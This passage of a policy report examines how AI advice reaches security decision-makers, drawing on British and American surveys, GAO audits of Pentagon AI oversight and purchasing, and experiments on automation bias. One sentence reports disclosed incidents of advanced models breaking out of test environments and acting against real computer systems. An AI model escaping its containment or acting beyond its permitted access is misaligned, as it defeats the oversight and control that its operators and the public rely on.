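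The reason is the base rate again. The score carries the test's mixture of accounts inside it, and the real mixture is different. An analyst who knows both can correct the score by working with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds in real use ÷ odds in the test)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds in the test were 1 to 1, and in the election they are 2,000 to 98,000, or about 0.02. Multiplying 9 by 0.02 gives corrected odds of about 0.18, which is the same 16 percent. Nobody knows the real share of state-run accounts in advance. If it were 10 percent instead of 2, the same score would mean a 50 percent chance, which has no term on the scale. The analyst needs to check a random sample of accounts to estimate that share before she can choose a word.

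Even a corrected figure would apply only to a single account. A minister wants to know whether a foreign government is trying to influence the election, but a state-run account might just be promoting tourism. Inferring the intention behind an account takes other evidence, and the officials in the exercise trusted AI least with that inference.

The analyst also has to rate her confidence in the probability estimate as high, moderate or low, according to how sound and stable its basis is. A single number from a model cannot serve as both the probability and the confidence rating. An analyst might judge something highly likely but with low confidence because the judgement depends entirely on one new classifier.

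Hughes and colleagues propose a way to translate a model's test results into these terms. Analysts would receive several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the probability term and word the confidence statement.

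A simple rating would spare ministers a page of statistics, but it could hide the problem in the example. The classifier was accurate in its test and consistent afterwards, so it might be rated excellent even though most of its alerts were wrong. An analyst would need to adjust for the real mix of accounts before producing the rating, because she could not work out the mix from the rating.

### What happened to the recommendations

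Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. PHIA should write guidance on describing the uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, including when analysts must tell readers that they used AI.
2. Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
3. The Intelligence Assessment Academy, which trains analysts, should find out what new training they need.
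4. National security decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI and on how agencies check it.
5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before meetings where an important decision depends on AI.
6. The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment, with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and records of bias.

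Ministers did not commit to any of them at the time. On the day of publication, in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised only that the government would "carefully consider" the findings, according to the UK government's news release. His party lost power less than three months later.

Hughes and colleagues' first recommendation was that PHIA should say when analysts must tell the minister that they relied on a language model. Eleven months after the study, the UK government published the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) and an explanation of the probability scale, and neither mentions AI. The standards do contain a general rule that analysts should record any methods they use and "may make reference to them in the product". So an analyst who relied on a language model should leave a note for auditors, but may decide whether to tell the minister.

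Training is less well documented. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, sets out the skills expected of analysts. These include using "existing and emerging technology" to organise information for analysis and audit. That technology could include AI, but the description of the skill does not cover how to question a model's output.

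Agencies may have done more in private. Guidance for secret systems, and any list of accredited ones, would probably be secret too. Hughes and colleagues said that they could not discuss in an unclassified report how far the assessment bodies had got with AI. The public record does not show whether the briefings, the training review or the accreditation programme went ahead. But the published standards suggest that the recommendation for guidance on wording had still not been carried out in March 2025.

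### What American practitioners told the Institute for Security and Technology

A larger group answered a more recent survey in the United States by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. IST sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. Each answered more than 70 questions, and IST offered them $150 for their time.

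Of the 111, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and former officials of the National Security Council. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, 35 percent named defence and command, and 16 percent named intelligence. Of the whole group, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The answers therefore mostly reflect the views of people who think about AI professionally, and are less informative about the views of, for example, a battery commander who has just received a new targeting tool.

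When IST asked respondents to rank the risks of bringing AI into the military, their top concern was that AI could accelerate decision cycles (the time from noticing an event to acting on it) beyond what human commanders can control. Sixty-two percent put this risk in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and the loss of American technological superiority to an opponent's AI came third.

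The same people also complained that the government is too slow. Asked about gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, the most common answer. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. Both complaints can be true, because a department can take three years to buy a defence against drones and still pressure an officer to approve a strike in thirty seconds. A reform that promises "faster decisions" could speed up purchasing but also increase the pressure on officers.

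Respondents saw intelligence analysis as one of AI's main benefits. For the military, 61 percent chose it as a leading opportunity, behind cyber defence at 73 percent. In a separate question about national security as a whole, 73 percent chose intelligence analysis and early warning. Their reasons resemble those of the British interviewees. One respondent wrote that an analyst today "drowns in volume". Others praised AI's ability to find connections between sources, though some warned about automation bias and said a human must still check the results.

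Many also feared that AI would corrupt the information leaders rely on. Fifty-one percent rated AI-enabled information warfare a high or critical threat to decisions by national leaders. Among possible threats of this kind, 55 percent ranked synthetic intelligence products (fabricated material that might influence leaders during a crisis) highly. Only systems that run and adapt influence campaigns by themselves, faster than anyone can counter them, ranked higher, at 60 percent.

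On what AI should never be allowed to do, the answers ranged from near agreement to a narrow majority:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not autonomously control nuclear command and control | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| AI may not conduct cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
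| AI may not escalate military operations autonomously | 65% |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI may not carry out mass surveillance | 52% |

The 96 percent figure concerns the step on which American policy was already clear. All but the last of these limits forbid a machine from deciding, controlling or acting. None covers a machine that advises the person who decides, and respondents disagreed much more about that use.

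IST asked 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, extra questions about nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of adding current or near-term AI to nuclear command and control outweigh the benefits, 21 percent were positive, and 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views. The risks most often ranked in the top three, each by 62 percent, were a mistaken or ambiguous recommendation from AI and automation bias under time pressure. In written answers, respondents feared an accidental launch after a false warning more than a deliberate attack.

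Some respondents distinguished between kinds of AI. They might trust a program that gives the same answer each time and whose steps an engineer can trace, but several thought a language model could not earn that trust. One objection was that an operator has no reliable way to confirm its output before a nuclear decision is due. This objection depends on how much time there is, so the same model might be acceptable for summarising inspection reports on a treaty, where an official has weeks to check each sentence. When asked about AI's most significant positive outcome, these respondents pointed to verifying and monitoring controls on nuclear weapons.

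### Data, staff and independent testing

IST also asked what would help or hinder the American military in adopting AI. Many respondents thought that data were a greater obstacle than computing power or talent. Military data are "stovepiped", one wrote, meaning that each organisation keeps its own and cannot easily share them. Secrecy rules make sharing harder, and different systems often cannot exchange information at all. Another respondent warned that without a unified and secure way of organising data, AI systems would be "operating blind".

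For example, an air force may hold recent pictures of a missile brigade while the army holds reports that half the brigade's vehicles are inflatable decoys. Software that can read only the air force's database will count the decoys as launchers. Buying a better model would not prevent this mistake. Connecting the databases could, but it would also give an intruder more to steal or alter in one place.

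Answers about adoption most often concerned staff. Respondents wanted a workforce that understands what AI can do and where it fails, and they complained that senior officials had too little technical expertise. Several said that if nobody in a department can judge an AI product, officials depend on the seller's description of it, and companies gain influence over policy as well as purchases. One respondent said that firms claim everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in national security settings.

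Respondents also raised a related concern, the lack of independent testing. They said there was too little investment in test and evaluation, and that the government had no reliable way to measure the most capable models itself. Several argued that officials therefore cannot verify how a system behaves before using it for a critical military function.

Other respondents saw caution as the problem. About a quarter of the answers on obstacles concerned slow and outdated purchasing, and many blamed a culture that punishes failure. One said that the military will not adopt AI successfully unless it is willing to "experience some failures". The two camps need not conflict if the failures happen in trials, where someone records them, but they do conflict when a commander wants a tool this month and the testers need six months.

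### How much weight the percentages can bear

IST recruited respondents through its own professional networks and then through people the first respondents suggested. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to be invited and to spend most of an hour answering the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Because the sample was not random, the usual margin of error, about nine points either way for a result of 62 percent among 111 people, does not apply. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the first ones on the list.

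The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body, funded the project and was also a partner in it. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some results are awkward for a campaigner. When asked about speed and safety, for instance, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute itself published, as evidence that different communities are coming to agree on limits for AI.

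The finding on catastrophe needs the most care. IST asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and separately how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for leadership in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45 percent placed the risk above their limit, 16 percent gave the same range for both and 39 percent placed it below. IST combines the first two groups to report that 61 percent rated the danger at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, less than a third of all respondents. IST also headed one chart with the claim that "most experts" put the risk above their acceptable threshold, which is true only if the 16 percent count as above it.

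The report is inconsistent about some smaller figures. It gives the share who consider testing and evaluation effective against catastrophic risks as 79 percent in one passage and 74 percent in another, and the share for technical safeguards as both 74 and 69 percent. The higher figures may leave out people who answered "unsure", but IST does not explain the difference. Either way, a large majority considers testing effective.

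The written answers should be treated differently. They were optional, and the researchers used language models to help find common themes before reading the full answers themselves. An anonymous sentence about stovepiped data may come from a general who ran a data programme or from a consultant who heard the complaint at a conference. It shows that someone thinks stovepiped data is a problem, but a reader cannot tell what that view is based on.

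The survey closed on 15 July 2026. In the following weeks, companies disclosed several incidents in which advanced models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and half of them gave figures between 15 and 75 percent. Because their estimates varied so widely, the same people might well have answered differently after these disclosures.

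### Where the British and American answers differ

*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), also published by the Turing Institute, studies British battlefield commanders, whom Hughes and colleagues had left out. It draws on existing literature and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading AI adoption. Its main themes include technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. It predicts that AI will change how headquarters are built, how armies plan to fight and how officers see themselves.

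The American survey supports parts of this. Its respondents also worried about private companies, and one wrote that the military could gain a lot if it is willing to change how it is organised. The two groups differed mainly in what they expected from speed. The British battlefield study lists greater agility among AI's potential benefits, while the Americans ranked faster decision cycles as the top danger. A commander who learns sooner that a bridge is down gains agility without a drawback, provided that his opponent's speed does not force him to respond sooner too.

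British and American answers differ more sharply on who should check an AI model. Hughes and colleagues make the analyst responsible for evaluating a model's error rates and allowing for them in the final judgment, which assumes that analysts can do this or will learn to. Many of the American respondents thought their government lacks people with these skills, and an accreditation programme like the one proposed in Britain would need the same people. Neither group measured how well serving analysts interpret error rates, so the question remains open. The answer may differ between an agency such as GCHQ and a small team in a foreign ministry.

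They also disagree about how trust in AI will change. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less reassurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that the special briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Several American nuclear specialists thought that no amount of familiarity would justify relying on a language model in a launch crisis, and one respondent wanted to keep AI out of intelligence and national security decisions altogether. Familiarity is a poor guide to whether a system deserves trust, since people can get used to one that is still often wrong. A better reason to drop the briefings would be a long record comparing a system's judgments with what actually happened. Some of the British interviewees had already suggested using AI to score the accuracy of past human assessments, and the same scoring could apply to the AI.

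## What auditors and official testers have found

The American practitioners' complaint about weak testing was an opinion, but auditors can check part of it against documents, usually by asking whether an agency follows its own rules.

### The rules auditors measure against

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to GAO, and a memorandum of May 2021 set out six tenets for what the department calls Responsible AI. They ask for:

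- governance, meaning oversight and clear accountability across the department
- warfighter trust, which comes from training, testing and real-time monitoring
- attention to risk throughout a product's life, from design to retirement
- requirements (the official statement of what a system must do) that include Responsible AI
- cooperation with allies, companies and universities
- a workforce that can do all this

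The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided this work into 64 planned efforts and assigned them to particular offices. It was meant to speed up adoption as well as prevent harm, on the theory that soldiers hesitate to use tools they do not trust. The tenets have limited force, however. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, told NPR in an interview carried by KJZZ that they come from a memo and not a department instruction, though the department had signalled that its staff should follow them.

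The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons requires that weapons leave commanders and operators room for human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive covers software that suggests targets when it is part of a weapon, such as an air-defence launcher that highlights aircraft for its operator. A program that shows the same suggestions on a screen in a headquarters, where an officer then orders a strike by other means, is not a weapon. The launcher detector in the border example would therefore fall outside the directive.

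Neither set of rules binds agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA. Congress placed AI duties on the intelligence agencies in the defence act for 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), whose addressees include the directors of the CIA and the FBI as well as the secretary of war. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum, NSM-25. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House says it replaced NSM-25 because the memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged them to depend on single vendors.

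NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that the new memorandum has nothing equivalent. EPIC is a privacy group concerned mainly with citizens' rights, but the old framework also covered advice to leaders. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. Britain's published standards for analysts contain no such rule.

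Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, reports that the new memorandum also requires the Pentagon to update its weapons directive, 3000.09, and review its purchasing so that it can adopt models from several vendors faster. Rocco writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that broadly welcomed the memorandum. Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm expects the memorandum's four themes (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) to become terms in government contracts, and thinks the revised weapons directive could radically change the American approach.

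Commentators disagree about whether US AI policy is becoming more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governance first to speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security issued three days earlier, and sees a more cautious and custodial stance. They use different baselines. Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with Biden's, while Klare compares the two directives with the free hand that Trump gave AI companies in 2025.

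### What officials on ten projects told GAO

By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across the department. For the review published on 14 October, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most respondents had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, according to KJZZ, and some of their projects were at an early stage.

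Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This is partly good news, because a team that has found a risk can address it. The other four may have safer projects, or their teams may not have looked hard enough.

Four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that no requirements in these cases matched the tenets, which could mean that the requirements omitted the tenets rather than contradicted them. For example, the requirements for a target recogniser might specify how far away and how quickly it must detect a tank, but not that an operator must be able to tell when it has become unreliable. Its engineers might add a warning anyway, but if they did not, the department would have no requirement to cite when deciding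 whether to accept the product.

Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their project after fielding. This is the most worrying answer for decision support, because without monitoring nobody would catch a failure like the launcher detector's in winter. These projects may still be monitored, but monitoring needs money, staff and access to data, and it is hard to arrange if the people building the system have not planned for it.

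In a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 projects. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so even that wide range is not reliable. The survey does show that missing monitoring plans are a real problem in the department.

### An oversight office with three staff

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, sets policy on Responsible AI, while the services and agencies carry it out. Its Responsible AI Division was authorised in 2023 to employ ten people but had three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, according to Military Times. The department had moved the whole AI office in August 2025, so that its head reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defence.

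The three people's job is to write guidance, provide tools and help others apply the tenets. The department does not ask them to review the 378 projects, which would be too many for three people. In the survey, six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would make it easier to follow the tenets, which suggests there is demand for this help.

The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from across the department discuss common problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article that quotes GAO's review, gives two examples. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under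 the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others' practices while building its own governance system.

The council still has no charter defining its members' duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO thinks the department would then be slow to resolve problems such as offices interpreting the guidance differently. For instance, an air force squadron and an army brigade might both report that they monitor a system, when one checks it weekly against new images and the other only records whether the software crashed.

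By April 2026, almost four years after the plan, 29 of its 64 efforts were still unfinished. This count weights important and trivial efforts equally. One of the first efforts completed was naming a Responsible AI lead in each component, which requires only a signature. One of the harder efforts is a toolkit for buyers, with standard contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. GAO reported that it was still under development in September 2025.

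The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider forcing the department to carry out two older recommendations: to define which organisations are responsible for what in joint AI work, and to assign responsibility and set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. HS Today's *'Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions' Needed for DoD Acquisitions* reports that in 2023 the department had not yet completed any of seven recommendations on AI collaboration from the year before. GAO did close another recommendation after the department built the principles of GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy.

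A division inside the AI office also has two tasks that can conflict. CDAO officials said it is meant to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, but also to speed up adoption and streamline regulatory barriers. Its parent, now the Super Intelligence Office, supports the targeting and command software Maven Smart System and aims to put such tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale", according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Staff close to the developers can learn about a fault early but will find it harder to insist on a delay.

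### What the purchasing files show

GAO's review of April 2026 is better documented than the October survey, although it covers fewer military projects. Its auditors studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they are not a representative sample. Four were military:

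- Maven, the target-finding programme
- Cyclops, software to improve targeting on the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle
- Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for the Army's AI and pays for testing
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot

Maven is the most instructive because it has run the longest. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, said the department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They later found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the programme depended on, so they added performance measures and requirements to later contracts.

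Maven's managers also struggled with data rights, because they had to decide how much of the software and data the government needed to own if it wanted other companies to compete for later contracts. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterwards. Ownership also affects safety, because if a company controls the labelled pictures used to train recognition software, the government may be unable to retrain the software when the enemy changes its camouflage, or to give the pictures to an independent tester.

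Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, said that well-defined universal tests do not exist because AI services vary so much. The White House budget office advises agencies to test with data that the vendor has not seen and that resemble the data in real use. Realistic test data are difficult for a military to choose because it does not know where it will fight next.

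The clearest case of brittleness in the review comes from disaster relief. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used software to find damaged buildings in aerial pictures, a task much like finding vehicles. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate on pictures from regions outside its training data, a problem called distribution shift. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for other users in the agency, which renewed its use of the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026 the agency had retired the project. Nothing in the review suggests that the fault caused a disaster, but the next buyer could easily have repeated the mistake.

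GAO found the same gap at the Pentagon. None of the four agencies required its staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so officials had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four accepted a recommendation to change this.

Cost also affects whether a system stays reliable, because a unit that cannot afford updates may keep using a model trained on outdated data. The Army rejected a proposal for the XM-30 that would have charged around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI licences, more than $500 million a year in total. Project Linchpin officials said buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the cost of the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

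In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It used a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules, which can attract firms that do not normally work for the government. GAO has found that such contracts risk reducing transparency and accountability, because the officials who write them must decide which protections to include.

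### Official tests and other inquiries

Public test results for military decision support are much harder to find than audits of offices and contracts. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which is independent of the programmes it assesses, publishes a yearly report organised largely around major weapons programmes. So software that reaches a headquarters through a small contract or a pilot project may never appear in it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, and the later budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

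Jamison (2025), in *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*, reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon's general policies for testing weapons omit four practices that leading companies use to deliver complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, use linked digital models of the product, and collect users' feedback throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations. Repeated testing and user feedback matter especially for machine learning, because a model can change with each update and the conditions it operates in can change between updates.

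In 2020 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that four military components and two contractors did not consistently apply security controls, including strong passwords, to the data they used for AI. Weak controls could let an intruder poison a model's training data. The audit is now six years old, and it did not examine whether anyone had done so.

Two British parliamentary committees have reported on related subjects, relying on evidence from witnesses and not testing any systems themselves. In *Proceed with Caution*, its December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems, a House of Lords committee urged the government to work for an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The Commons Defence Committee concluded in January 2025 that Britain's defence AI industry was underdeveloped.

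### Is delay the greater risk?

The Pentagon has replied to its critics that caution also carries risks. In January 2026 Hegseth said military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He called staffing and committee cycles that last months or years unacceptable.

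Part of this is clearly right. Officials at every agency in GAO's April review said that traditional purchasing is poorly suited to the speed of AI development, and Linchpin's staff said the usual five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. Losses from delay are also easy to overlook. If a launcher kills a platoon, the incident report will not mention the better detector that would have found the launcher.

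The audits offer less support for the idea that safety work causes the delay. The Responsible AI council did not meet for months, so it could not have slowed projects during that time, and officials in four components said its absence made their work harder. GAO also traced delays to a shortage of data scientists and engineers, unclear ownership of data and slow contract approval. Cutting the Responsible AI Division would fix none of these problems. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". GAO also argues that responsible practices speed up adoption. That claim needs evidence too, ideally a comparison of how quickly projects that followed the tenets and projects that ignored them delivered tools that troops kept using.

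Starting Maven without requirements got the programme moving. Its officials later worked in 90-day cycles and gave several companies small contracts to try their products before committing to larger ones. But for some time the government could not hold its suppliers to their promises. The later contracts show that a programme can specify what it is paying for and still keep much of its speed.

Whether to test first depends heavily on what happens after fielding. Suppose a commander can use a new detector at once or after a two-month test that would reveal any hidden fault. The detector has an 80 percent chance of working, in which case it is worth 10 points a month, and a 20 percent chance of having a fault, in which case it does 30 points of harm a month until someone notices.

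| | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Wait two months for the test | 0.8 × 10 × 2 = 16 |
| Use now, fault noticed after six months | 0.2 × 30 × 6 = 36 |
| Use now, fault noticed after one month | 0.2 × 30 × 1 = 6 |

The commander should wait if nobody would notice the fault for six months, but if her staff would notice it within a month, Hegseth is right that she should use the detector now. He could also be right in a war with poor monitoring. If a working detector were worth 30 points a month, waiting would lose 48 points, though a war would probably also make the fault more harmful.

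The case for speed is strongest where monitoring is good, which three of the ten respondents could not promise. The January strategy does order the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. If units collect those figures honestly and act on them, the figures could provide much of the monitoring that fast fielding needs. The case for speed also depends on the task. A chatbot that drafts leave forms can go into use early because a clerk will see most of its mistakes, but when an AI system misses a launcher, the mistake may go unnoticed until the launcher fires.

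The same strategy gives Responsible AI a meaning that has little to do with monitoring. According to GAO, it calls for the department to use models free from usage policies (AI companies' rules forbidding certain uses of their products) that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide what a military may lawfully do. But removing a company's restrictions does not make its model more accurate, and it removes one of the few outside checks on unsuitable uses.

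On 21 September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had raised a related worry at a hearing in May 2025. He said the department had enough leaders but was often unclear about who was responsible for what.

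### What audits miss

GAO's auditors examined a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose the military cases for the April review. The Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders cannot tell what the auditors left out. GAO has less access to the intelligence agencies. A 2011 directive generally lets them withhold information about their core activities, including analysis and analytical techniques, from GAO and leaves that oversight to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI tool that helps write the president's daily briefing would probably fall under this exception.

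Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the findings. An official who tells an auditor that her project has no monitoring plan may create work for herself, so the real situation could be worse than the survey suggests. Others may complain about staff shortages because they want a larger budget.

The rules have also changed since the auditors collected their data. The October review's main staffing and progress figures date from February and April 2026, before the June memorandum and the renaming of the AI office. The contracts in the April review end in February 2025, before the department's large agreements with AI companies. A project that looked disorganised then may be better organised now, or its managers may have decided that the tenets no longer matter.

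A unit could have a Responsible AI lead, a charter and complete forms and still rely on a detector that fails in snow, while a unit with none of these might have a sergeant who checks the pictures every morning. To judge outcomes, auditors would need to know what the software recommended, what the operator saw and did, and what was on the ground. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the department to keep some of this information for target selection. What was on the ground is the hardest to establish, because after a strike there may be nobody left who can say whether a targeted vehicle was a launcher.

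## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Unlike auditors, experimenters control the advice that people receive and know the right answer. They can therefore count how often people change a right answer to a wrong one because of the advice, and how often they reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Few such experiments concern security decisions, and most of their participants have not been soldiers.

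### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, a thousand each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represent each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represent only city dwellers.

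Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was hidden. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers called the adviser either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described it as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no adviser, for comparison. Participants faced no consequences for mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy one.

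Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience of using it. They estimate that the chance of people changing their answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 percent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 percent at the top. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people with no experience of AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more understand how it can go wrong.

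The top end of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The rise and fall is also small compared with the differences between individuals, so AI background is nearly useless for predicting what any one person will do.

Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and probably in other ways too. Their result therefore does not show that the short AI briefings Hughes and colleagues recommended for British officials would move sceptics into the credulous middle group.

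### When changing your mind is a mistake

Changing an answer after hearing advice is not an error in itself. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability p and the adviser is right with probability a. The person gives way in a share s of the cases where they disagree. If their mistakes are independent,

final accuracy = p + s × (a − p)

Deferring to an adviser makes a person more accurate if the adviser is right more often than they are, and less accurate if the adviser is right less often. For example, someone who is right 77 percent of the time and defers in a fifth of disagreements would be right 81 percent of the time with an adviser who is right 95 percent of the time, but 72 percent of the time with one who is right half the time.

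In the experiment, the adviser was right about half the time, and participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice. Both results are close to chance, so most of the switching that Horowitz and Kahn measured probably did little harm to accuracy. The experiment shows how readily people defer to advice, but not how much deferring reduces their accuracy.

Their appendix comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, it counts only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About half of these changes were improvements among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad, though again few people were at the top of the AI background scale.

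### The same test at West Point

A follow-up paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the task in May 2025 and earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course mark for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly.

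In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

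They suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but concede that their data cannot prove it. After they adjusted for the other differences, a person's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case for AI training. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores removes some of that advantage, but it cannot remove a difference in effort between cadets answering for their course director and members of the public taking a survey. The three years between the two surveys also complicate the comparison, because chatbots became common in that time.

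Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion. They say that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which would produce about 520 trials with AI advice. The comparison contains 516. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI say the same and kept her answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. People in crises do reject correct machine output, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but 45 percent is probably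 a large overestimate of how often it happened in this experiment.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. Relying on test results makes an officer safer only if the tests resemble the conditions she is in. Otherwise she would, for example, trust a launcher detector in January because it had passed its trials in summer.

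### The Air Force's planning sprints

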